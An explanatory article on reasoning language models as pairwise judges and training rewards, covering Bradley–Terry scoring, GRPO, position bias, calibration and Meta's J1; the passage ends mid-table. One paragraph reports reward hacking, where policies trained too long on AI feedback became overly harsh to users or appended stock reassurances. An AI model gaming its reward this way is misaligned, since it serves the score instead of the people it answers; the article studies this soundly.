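# Reasoning models as pairwise judges: how reliable their comparisons are and how they are used as a training reward

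## What does a reasoning model do when it is asked which of two answers is better?

Developers of AI systems need to know which of a model's answers are good, but for most requests, such as those for an essay or career advice, no program can check. Developers often ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read two answers to the same request and name the better one. A model used this way is called a judge. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used reasoning models as judges. These models write out their reasoning at length before choosing an answer. Developers use the choices to evaluate other models and as a reward for training them.

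*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A was "Dolphin and shark." Answer B was "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." B reads better but names one animal too many. A judge that the researchers had trained to reason about comparisons first wrote that A lacked depth and B gave more detail, then that B named three species when the question asked for two, and it chose A. The same model without that training compared the answers under six headings, including helpfulness, depth and creativity, rated B as fuller under four of them, and chose B.

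The headings came from the prompt, which Mahan and colleagues had adapted from one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Many later judges reused the wording of that earlier prompt. Its instructions are to be impartial, consider a list of qualities, avoid favouring an answer for its position or length, and give a short explanation followed by a letter for A, B or a tie.

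This procedure is called pairwise comparison. The judge's final choice is the verdict, and the text before it is the reasoning trace. The alternative is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees a single answer and gives it a score, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. A reasoning judge writes an extended trace before its verdict, either because it was trained to or because the model has a built-in thinking mode. A non-reasoning judge gives its verdict immediately or after a short explanation. The difference is one of degree, and the ocean example is close to the boundary because both judges wrote only a few paragraphs.

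### Why comparisons, and how they become numbers

People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a main reason for collecting comparisons, and add that qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in one correct response. Zheng and colleagues warned that scoring answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, since four answers make six pairs and sixteen make 120.

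A comparison yields only a winner, while training usually needs a number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference in quality:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

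Two answers of equal quality each win half the time. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example of what the assumption implies. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the quality gaps are about 0.41 and 0.85. The gap between A and C must then be about 1.25, so A has to beat C with probability 0.778. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so adding ten to every r leaves them unchanged, and comparisons can never reveal an answer's quality on an absolute scale. To estimate the qualities from data, one maximises the average of log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), which finds the values that make the observed choices most probable.

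Zhang and Ranganath point out that real preferences need not fit a model that gives each answer a fixed score. A judge that reads both answers together need not fit it either. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of fixed scores can reproduce. Mahan and colleagues considered this flexibility an advantage, because their judge estimates the preference directly without assuming such scores. It is awkward for most training methods, though, because they need one number per answer.

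### How a preference trains a model

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates new answers, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rated answers more likely. A conventional reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula. A generative reward model produces its reward by writing text, often with reasoning, and Lambert treats the term as another name for a language-model judge.

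A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy can raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback keeps this pipeline, but a model makes some or all of the comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*, and they also saw reward hacking. When they trained the policy for too long, it was too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or it ended most of its replies to such prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

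When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers directly, without a judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) compare three sources of reward in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Human labels are expensive, AI labels carry the biases of the model that wrote them, and automatic checks work only for particular kinds of task. The case for judges is therefore strongest on tasks that can't be checked automatically, where judges' mistakes are also hardest to catch.

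One reinforcement learning method recurs throughout this field. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each request the policy samples several answers, the rollout group, and each answer receives a reward r_i. GRPO then rates the answer relative to its group:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers have rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n lowers the best answer's advantage to 1.16. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

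An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network. *DeepSeekMath* also argues for GRPO on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so it makes sense to use their scores only to compare such answers. This argument applies at least as well to a pairwise judge. Developers can turn the judge's verdicts into a win-rate reward, which is the share of comparisons that an answer wins against the rest of its group.

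### Four things a verdict can be right about

Measuring how often a judge is right requires labels for which answer in each pair is better. Researchers take these labels from at least four sources, and the same verdict can be right by one source's labels and wrong by another's.

Human preference is the oldest standard for checking a judge's verdicts. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes and found agreement above 80%, about the rate at which the humans agreed with each other. When people disagree this often, a judge cannot match all of them, and a score well below 100% may be as good as the labels allow. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also treats human votes as the truth, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Measured against those votes, a judge's raw verdicts can rank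 the models in the wrong order.

A judge can be wrong about factual correctness even when it can solve the problem on its own. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples asks for the total price of some books: five at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The two answers were $115 and $295, both wrong, since the total is $280. GPT-4 declared the second answer correct. Its trace listed the right subtotals, 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it got 280, so the wrong answer in the prompt had apparently influenced its arithmetic. A person in a hurry might well have chosen $295 too, as the more plausible figure, and the verdict would then have counted as correct by the standard of human preference.

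Scores on a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations suggest how far these two standards can diverge. One part of the benchmark takes its labels from human votes, and the other from questions with checkable answers. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for both. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored almost the same on the human votes (67.1% and 68.0%), but DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher on the checkable questions (76.5%, against 57.6% for GPT-4o).

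A third kind of label comes from written principles. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them for harmlessness; one asks which answer sounds more like something a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Which answer counts as better then depends on the wording. In the group's earlier work, crowdworkers choosing the more harmless answer often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told workers to prefer, between two equally harmless answers, the one that engaged with the request and explained its objections. For the same two answers, choosing the evasive one could therefore be right under the first instruction and wrong under the second.

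The last standard is agreement with a stronger judge. Researchers may treat one model's verdicts as the truth and measure everything else against them; that model is the gold-standard judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) describes a similar approach for 600 true-or-false judgments. The researchers built 60 judges by varying the prompt, the reasoning effort and the model. When at least 90% of the judges agreed on an item, the majority verdict became its label. This settled 553 items, and the researchers resolved the other 47 by hand. Such labels take little manual work and are probably adequate for easy items. But if nearly all the judges make the same mistake, the label is wrong, and a judge that gets the item right is marked wrong.

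Even a simple case like the ocean example can lack a clear winner. All the animals in both answers live in the sea, so the answers are about equally accurate. Strictly, none of the names refers to a single species, but both answers share this fault and neither judge mentioned it. A is better under a principle that puts following instructions first, but we don't know how a panel of readers would have voted.

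### Accuracy when the order can matter

A judge has to read one answer before the other, and swapping their order sometimes changes the verdict. Researchers therefore often show each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge sees ten pairs this way, 20 presentations in all. It is right in both orders on five pairs, right in only one order on three, and wrong in both on two.

Per-order accuracy is the share of single presentations that the judge gets right, which here is (5 × 2 + 3) / 20 = 13/20, or 65%. Both-orders accuracy, called position-consistent accuracy in some papers, is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, which is five out of ten, or 50%. A verdict flip is a pair on which the judge chooses a different answer after the order is swapped. This happens on three of the ten pairs, or 30%.

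| Judge, on ten pairs | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders | Per-order accuracy | Both-orders accuracy | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 5 | 3 | 2 | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

A judge that guesses at random each time will average 50% accuracy across the two orders, but it will pick the better answer in both orders only 25% of the time. A both-orders accuracy of 45% is therefore above chance. If the judge always picks an answer, its average accuracy exceeds its both-orders accuracy by half the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where swapping the order changes its choice.

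*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of machine-learning experiments, one taken from a published paper and the other a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time in a single order, but it was correct in both orders on only 43% of pairs. The 23-point gap implies that it changed its choice on roughly 46% of pairs when the order was swapped, close to the 50% expected from random choice. The reasoning in the traces can change along with the verdict. In one example, a model that read the sound design first objected that the flawed one left certain failures out of its win-rate calculation. When the order was reversed, the model praised the same omission for isolating the effect under study.

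A judge flips when it prefers a different answer after the order of the two is swapped. Flips suggest position bias, the tendency for a verdict to depend on which answer comes first, only when they mostly favor the same position. A judge that chose by coin toss would have no such bias but would still flip half the time. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge that picks the worse answer in both orders never flips.

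Published figures do not all use the same measure, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. Whitehouse and colleagues follow each benchmark's custom, using a single random order for some benchmarks and both orders for others. In their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small non-reasoning model, the choice makes a large difference. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the model judged 67.4% of pairs correctly with the answers in one order, 42.3% with the order reversed, and 32.3% in both orders.

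### From 2022 to the first trained reasoning judges

Bai and colleagues were already using a model to make reasoned comparisons in 2022. Their policy wrote two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harmful output. A second model, the feedback model, then received the conversation, one of the 16 principles drawn at random, and the two answers as options A and B. In the basic version, the feedback model wrote no explanation. The researchers used the probability it gave to each letter as the label, so the label reflected how uncertain the model was. They mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a reward model on the mixture.

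In a second version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers tried this because, in tests on 438 comparisons, reasoning had made the larger models clearly more accurate, and averaging over five traces had helped a little more. But the traces usually ended by naming a winner, so the model then gave the matching letter a probability of nearly 1, even in close cases. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping them to 40–60%, the range the researchers kept, improved them further. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why this would have worked. A label of 0.99 pushes the reward gap between two answers towards 4.6, while a label of 0.6 pushes it towards 0.41. The clamped labels still showed which answer had won but kept almost no information about the judge's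 confidence.

A year later Zheng and colleagues named the practice LLM-as-a-judge and tested it systematically, using the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, about 3,000 expert votes and a similar number of votes from the public. They were interested in judges for evaluation, and the high agreement with humans made judges a standard evaluation tool. They also found some of the first evidence that reasoning could reduce a judge's errors. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 6 trials when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first, and in 3 when it was given a reference solution.

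Earlier judges reasoned mostly because they were prompted to, but in 2024 Mahan and colleagues trained a model to do it. Their 8-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning traces and verdicts for pairs with known labels, then learned to favour the traces that led to the right verdict over those that led to the wrong one. On general requests like those in its training data, it only matched a conventional Bradley–Terry reward model, at about 74%. It did better on unfamiliar material. After training on one collection of mathematics, coding and logic comparisons, the conventional model scored below chance on the reasoning questions of another benchmark, where the judge that wrote traces scored 87.2%.

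In 2025 several groups moved to reinforcement learning, in which the judge generates new reasoning traces throughout training and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. Examples include DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and Meta's J1, which appeared within a few months of each other.

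## What changes when the judge reasons before it answers?

Judges such as J1 are trained on comparisons and also write a long reasoning trace. To measure the effect of the trace alone, researchers use hybrid models, which can answer the same prompt with or without extended reasoning. A common choice is Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with a setting that turns thinking mode on or off without changing the weights.

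### Three small models with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared judging with and without reasoning first in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used pairs from RewardBench, which labels one answer in each pair as better. The benchmark has four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (where the differences are subtle, or the answer with better style is less correct), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). The judges saw each pair in both orders. The researchers treat 50% as the score of random guessing, so their accuracy figures count each order separately.

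They also tried to improve the non-thinking judge by giving it labelled examples of other comparisons, a rubric (a checklist for the type of request), or a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a stronger model. In another variant, they combined repeated verdicts into one. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent. Compute is relative to the non-thinking judge without help, and the averages weight the four categories equally.

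| Qwen3 4B as judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| No thinking, repeated verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| No thinking, seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| No thinking, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| No thinking, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
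| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised the average by about 10.5 points at 1.8 times the compute. Seven worked examples raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times the compute, because the judge reread all seven for every pair. Jayarao and colleagues emphasise this contrast, but worked examples used the most compute of the alternatives. The rubric raised the average slightly more than the examples, with very little extra compute. The reference answer added 6.2 points, although the compute estimate leaves out what Sonnet used to write it. On the Reasoning pairs, none of the alternatives came within ten points of thinking.

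Thinking raised average accuracy by about ten points at all three model sizes. With thinking on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 77.9%, almost as much as the 4-billion-parameter model without it. Thinking could add little to the larger model's accuracy on ordinary Chat pairs, because both modes were right 93% of the time. On Chat Hard, the thinking mode alone was right on 22.5% of items, and the non-thinking mode alone on 4.0%. Some of that 4.0% may be noise, because both modes sample their text with some randomness.

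The compute figures are theoretical estimates that include reading the prompt, which takes nearly the same compute with or without reasoning. The compute for generating text rose much more than the total, by a factor of about four on Chat pairs and seven on Reasoning pairs. The estimates are also rough, because they use the same amount of reading compute for the smallest and largest models, which can't be right.

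Safety was an exception to the general result because the rubric helped more than thinking did. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with thinking. The rubric raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, while thinking raised it only to 71.7%. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments apply a policy, and the rubrics spelled the policy out. This seems right, but the rubrics also gave the judge a lot of help. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests began by stating that the correct behaviour was to refuse. In ordinary use, a judge would have to determine whether a request was dangerous. The researchers do not report results for thinking and a rubric together.

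The smallest model was not a usable judge with or without thinking. Thinking raised its accuracy from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning, but it stayed below 50% on Chat Hard (46.6%) and Safety (48.1%), which Jayarao and colleagues describe as worse than random. Formatting may partly explain this, because with thinking on, the model gave no readable verdict on 7.0% of Chat Hard items and 4.3% of Safety items. If these counted as errors, its readable verdicts were right about half the time, about as often as guessing would be.

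Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often irrelevant changes altered the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts on a sample of 1,000 pairs. They swapped the order of the answers, or added a sentence to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer or that a human expert wrote one of them. They also had another model pad the worse answer to test the effect of length. Thinking raised average consistency in every test. It rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when the order changed, from 86.6% to 91.8% with the claim about majority opinion, and from 73.9% to 83.5% with padding. The gain was smallest for claims about who wrote an answer (91.2% to 93.2%), and on Chat Hard these claims changed the verdict more often with thinking than without.

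Part of the improvement in the order test follows from higher accuracy alone, since a judge that is right in 96% of single presentations can flip on at most 8% of pairs. Thinking also improved accuracy in other languages, raising the average from 75.6% to 84.5% on a sample from a version of RewardBench that covers 23 language variants.

### Where reasoning helps and where it hurts

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Its non-reasoning judge still wrote a short explanation, so the paper was in effect comparing short traces with long ones. Reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion one, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for an 8-billion one. With reasoning, the smallest model used 19 times as many tokens (the word fragments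 that models read and write), and the other two used about six times as many.

Reasoning improved accuracy mostly in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The average gain therefore depends heavily on a benchmark's mix of questions. Mathematics and code make up nearly half of RewardBench, while knowledge questions make up half of JudgeBench. Whitehouse and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, was far ahead of GPT-4o on questions with checkable answers but level with it on human votes.

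To explain the differences, Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found three patterns. One is that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something. In one mathematics pair, solving the problem required counting how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 7 + 1 = 8. The non-reasoning judge preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, even though it miscounted the contribution of 49. The reasoning judge did the calculation, found the mistake and chose the other answer.

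Reasoning is unnecessary when the better answer is obvious. In one comparison, two answers explained why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. Both judges correctly chose iron oxide, so the longer reasoning trace used more compute without improving the verdict.

The third pattern is that reasoning can bring in irrelevant considerations. In a multiple-choice question about a medical examination, one option concerned a 128 Hz tuning fork, which doctors use to test whether a patient can feel vibration. The reasoning judge treated the question as mainly about vibration and marked down the better answer for choosing a different option. The non-reasoning judge chose correctly, but on weak grounds. It favored the answer for being more detailed and settling on a single option. The reasoning judge may have been wrong about the medicine, and the other judge may have been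 lucky. Zhang and colleagues do not report how common each pattern is, so the cases are best read as illustrations.

How much reasoning helps also depends on the judge's size. Zhang and colleagues found that the two modes complemented each other less as models grew, because larger non-reasoning judges were already more accurate. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, thinking gave 8-billion-parameter judges a clear improvement but did little for larger ones, and it helped more with checkable reasoning than with open-ended tasks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that telling judges to give a verdict without an explanation generally made them less consistent. On difficult pairs, consistency worsened by 52% for Qwen3-30B, while stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

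These experiments probably don't compare reasoning with no reasoning at all. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) shows that hybrid models still reason somewhat when their thinking mode is off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. If judges do the same, the measured gains understate the difference between reasoning and not reasoning. The gains also come mostly from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results for larger models suggest that a strong judge would gain less on pairs of the same difficulty. Reasoning could help strong judges more on harder pairs, where there is more to verify.

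### Reasoning only when it is worth the cost

Reasoning about every pair is wasteful if the two modes usually agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small neural network that decides whether the judge should reason, based on a numerical representation of the request and both answers. Training maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost below a budget. It also gives extra weight to examples the router handles badly, so that it works better on unfamiliar requests. In one test, the researchers paired an ordinary Llama model with a related model trained to reason. The ordinary model scored 67.3%, and the reasoning model scored 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. The router scored 80.4% at about 2.5 times the cost, while choosing between the models at random scored 75.0% at 2.9 times the cost. The router could outscore the reasoning model because the ordinary model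 is right on some pairs that the reasoning model gets wrong. Asking the judge whether it needed to reason could not replace the router, since Qwen3 models answered yes for more than 99% of pairs.

Agreement among short responses can also signal whether a judge needs to reason at length. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a generative reward model produce several short responses to the same input. If at least 80% of them agree, the method accepts the shared answer; otherwise the model reasons at length. About 58% of their benchmark samples needed no long reasoning. However, agreement doesn't imply correctness. If a judge always prefers the more polished answer, its short responses will agree, and the method will skip long reasoning even on pairs where it could correct the mistake.

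### What happens to the judge's confidence

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a judge answers directly with A or B, these probabilities contain more information than the letter it produces. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual calculation for a judge that answers yes or no, and it carries over to pairs:

p(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

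Here q is the probability of each letter at the point where the verdict appears. If q is 0.54 for A and 0.36 for B, with the rest on other tokens, then p(A) is 0.6. The judge will usually write A, as it would if p(A) were 0.99, so the letter alone doesn't show whether the preference is slight or strong.

A graded preference can be more useful than a single letter because people disagree about which answer is better. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) treats the correct output for a pair as the share of people who would prefer each answer, whereas a single letter can only show the majority's choice. A graded preference also helps when the order of the answers affects the verdict. Suppose a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The two letters would contradict each other, but the average probability of 0.65 still favours that answer.

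Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining a judge's outputs when it sees each pair in both orders. They had Llama-3.1-8B choose A, B or a tie on RewardBench pairs. When they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two, accuracy was 56.7%, with ties counted as half right. When they averaged the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a verdict, it was 73.1%.

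Wang and colleagues also found that much of this gradation disappears if the judge explains its reasoning first. They measured spread by the standard deviation of the probabilities, which for two options is the square root of p(1 − p). It is 0.5 for an even split and 0.3 for a split of 90 to 10. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average spread was 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.002 after a brief explanation. Its direct verdicts were therefore usually lopsided, and the explanation removed nearly all the remaining spread. Llama-3.1-8B's average spread fell proportionally less, from 0.318 to 0.215.

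The reason is that most of the uncertainty moves into the trace. A judge could write many different traces for the same pair, and its overall preference is an average over all of them:

P(A) = sum over traces t of P(t) × P(A given t)

Suppose a judge concludes that A is better in six out of ten possible reasoning traces and that B is better in the other four. Its overall preference for A is then about 0.6. But once it has written one trace and named a winner, the probability it assigns to the matching letter is close to 1, as in Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiments. That probability measures how faithfully the verdict follows the trace, but it gives almost no information about how close the decision was.

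*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the effect in a judge with four possible verdicts, one of which is that the evidence conflicts. The judge filled in a reasoning field before the verdict field, and its reasoning had already determined the verdict by then, so a negligible probability for "conflicting" did not show that the judge had never considered it. No published test seems to compare verdict probabilities in the same reasoning model with thinking on and off. Wang and colleagues' judges wrote only short explanations, but a long trace that ends by naming a winner should have at least as strong an effect.

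Losing gradation in the judge's probabilities doesn't necessarily make its verdicts worse. In Wang and colleagues' pairwise tests on RewardBench, explaining before answering lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.6% to 74.2%, even when the tests used the full probabilities in both cases. For the smaller model, the benefit of reasoning outweighed the loss of gradation. That loss matters mainly for uses that need a measure of confidence, such as sending close comparisons to a human reviewer or giving uncertain ones less weight in training.

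One alternative is to ask the judge how sure it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares these stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs. Most token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2, and they were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often each answer won. Where the average token probability for answer A was 3%, A won 31% of the time. The average gap between probability and win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. But when the judge stated a 60% to 80% chance that A would win, A won only 46% of the time.

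*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to estimate confidence for judges that reason, including Meta's J1 models. These were the judge's stated confidence, the level of agreement among ten separate traces, and a probe, which is a simple linear model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether the verdict is right. The paper grouped verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. For the 8-billion-parameter J1 on questions with checkable answers, the gap was 0.21 for stated confidence, 0.26 for agreement and 0.07 for the probe. Agreement did worst even though it comes closest to the average over traces in the formula above, because the ten traces often agreed on the wrong answer. The judge's overall preference was therefore a poor guide to how likely it was to be right.

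The ranking reversed on RewardBench, where the same J1 model's stated confidence was off by less than 0.01 and the probe by 0.19. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark being easy, because a judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right, while the probe's confidence is too low. The probe also needs labelled verdicts for training and access to the judge's activations. Developers who use a closed model through a commercial interface can't get those activations, so they have to use stated confidence or pay to sample more traces.

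## How are models trained to compare answers by reasoning?

A thinking mode applies a model's general-purpose reasoning to judging, but developers can also train a model to reason specifically about comparisons. This is hard because preference data usually records which answer won but rarely why, so the model lacks good reasoning traces to imitate.

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on pairs of answers where they already know which answer is better. The model writes a reasoning trace and a verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches the known label. The model then becomes more likely to write traces that tend to end in correct verdicts, and nobody has to specify what a good trace looks like. The method also works for essays or career advice, because the program only has to check which of the two answers the model chose.

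However, with two options, careless reasoning leads to the right choice about half the time, and it then receives the same reward as sound reasoning. The method relies on sound reasoning being right more often over many pairs, although some later methods add a separate reward for the quality of the reasoning.

### J1 step by step

J1, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained at Meta, applies this idea with few additions. To get labeled pairs without having human annotators compare answers, the researchers reused 22,000 synthetic pairs from EvalPlanner, an earlier reasoning judge from an overlapping team. About 17,000 of the pairs start from WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. For each request, a language model wrote an altered version and then answered that version. If a user asked for a one-paragraph summary of a report, for example, the altered request might ask for a list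 of its recommendations. The resulting answer is fluent but addresses a slightly different question, so it serves as the worse answer to the original request. The other 5,000 pairs start from MATH, a set of competition problems with known solutions, and use an answer that reached a wrong result as the worse one.

Each pair of answers appears twice in the same training batch, once in each order. The judge generates five reasoning traces for each order, and each trace ends with a verdict of A or B. In the basic version, a trace gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

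GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If three of the five verdicts are right, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct trace gets an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero, so the judge learns only from presentations on which its verdicts disagree.

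Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a consistency reward, which is 1 only when the judge picks the better answer in both orders. They did not use it to train their main models. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of those models and of the Llama models they were trained from. PPE is Preference Proxy Evaluations, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and avoids being swayed by style. For JudgeBench, a judgement counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

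| Judge | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable questions | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 55.5 | 53.0 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
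| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

Training helped most on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The RewardBench figures are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep. Agreement with human votes improved much less, by 0.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter judge. The training data may be part of the reason. A judge can identify many of the worse WildChat answers by noticing that they don't fit the request, whereas people voting on chatbot answers often have to choose between two that both fit.

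J1 and EvalPlanner were trained on the same pairs but with different methods. EvalPlanner used two rounds of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one stored text over another, while J1 generated new traces throughout training. J1 did better on every benchmark at 8 billion parameters, but at 70 billion the gap was small and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench. The two judges also used different prompts, but this probably matters little, since J1 scored about the same when Whitehouse and colleagues trained it with an EvalPlanner-style prompt, which tells the judge to plan its evaluation before carrying it out.

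General training in reasoning was not an adequate substitute for training to judge. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. As a judge, the fine-tuned model scored 46.0% on JudgeBench, below the original Llama model and 14 points below J1.

DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, beat J1 on every benchmark in the table except RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that J1 is better on requests with no checkable answer. J1 does lead in two RewardBench categories of such requests, Chat Hard (90.1% against 83.6%) and Safety (91.9% against 86.4%), but DeepSeek-R1 leads by 1.7 points on the human votes.

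J1's pairwise traces settled at around 500 tokens. In them, the model typically lists criteria, writes a reference answer, compares the two answers with it, and goes back to check whether an answer is correct. Whitehouse and colleagues present these as habits that the model learned in training, but only the repeated checking clearly goes beyond the prompt, which already includes instructions to give criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer.

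### Two answers together or one at a time

J1 also has a pointwise version, which scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. The researchers had no correct scores to train it on, so they used the same pairs. The judge scores the two answers separately, and both traces receive a reward if the better answer gets the higher score. This version cannot have position bias, but it can give both answers the same score.

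The table below compares the versions. The average accuracy column gives the mean over the two orders. A tie from a pointwise judge counts as half right in that column and as wrong in the both-orders column.

| Judge | PPE checkable, average | PPE checkable, both orders | PPE checkable, flips or ties | JudgeBench, average | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B, one random order in training | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 53.9 | 36.6 |
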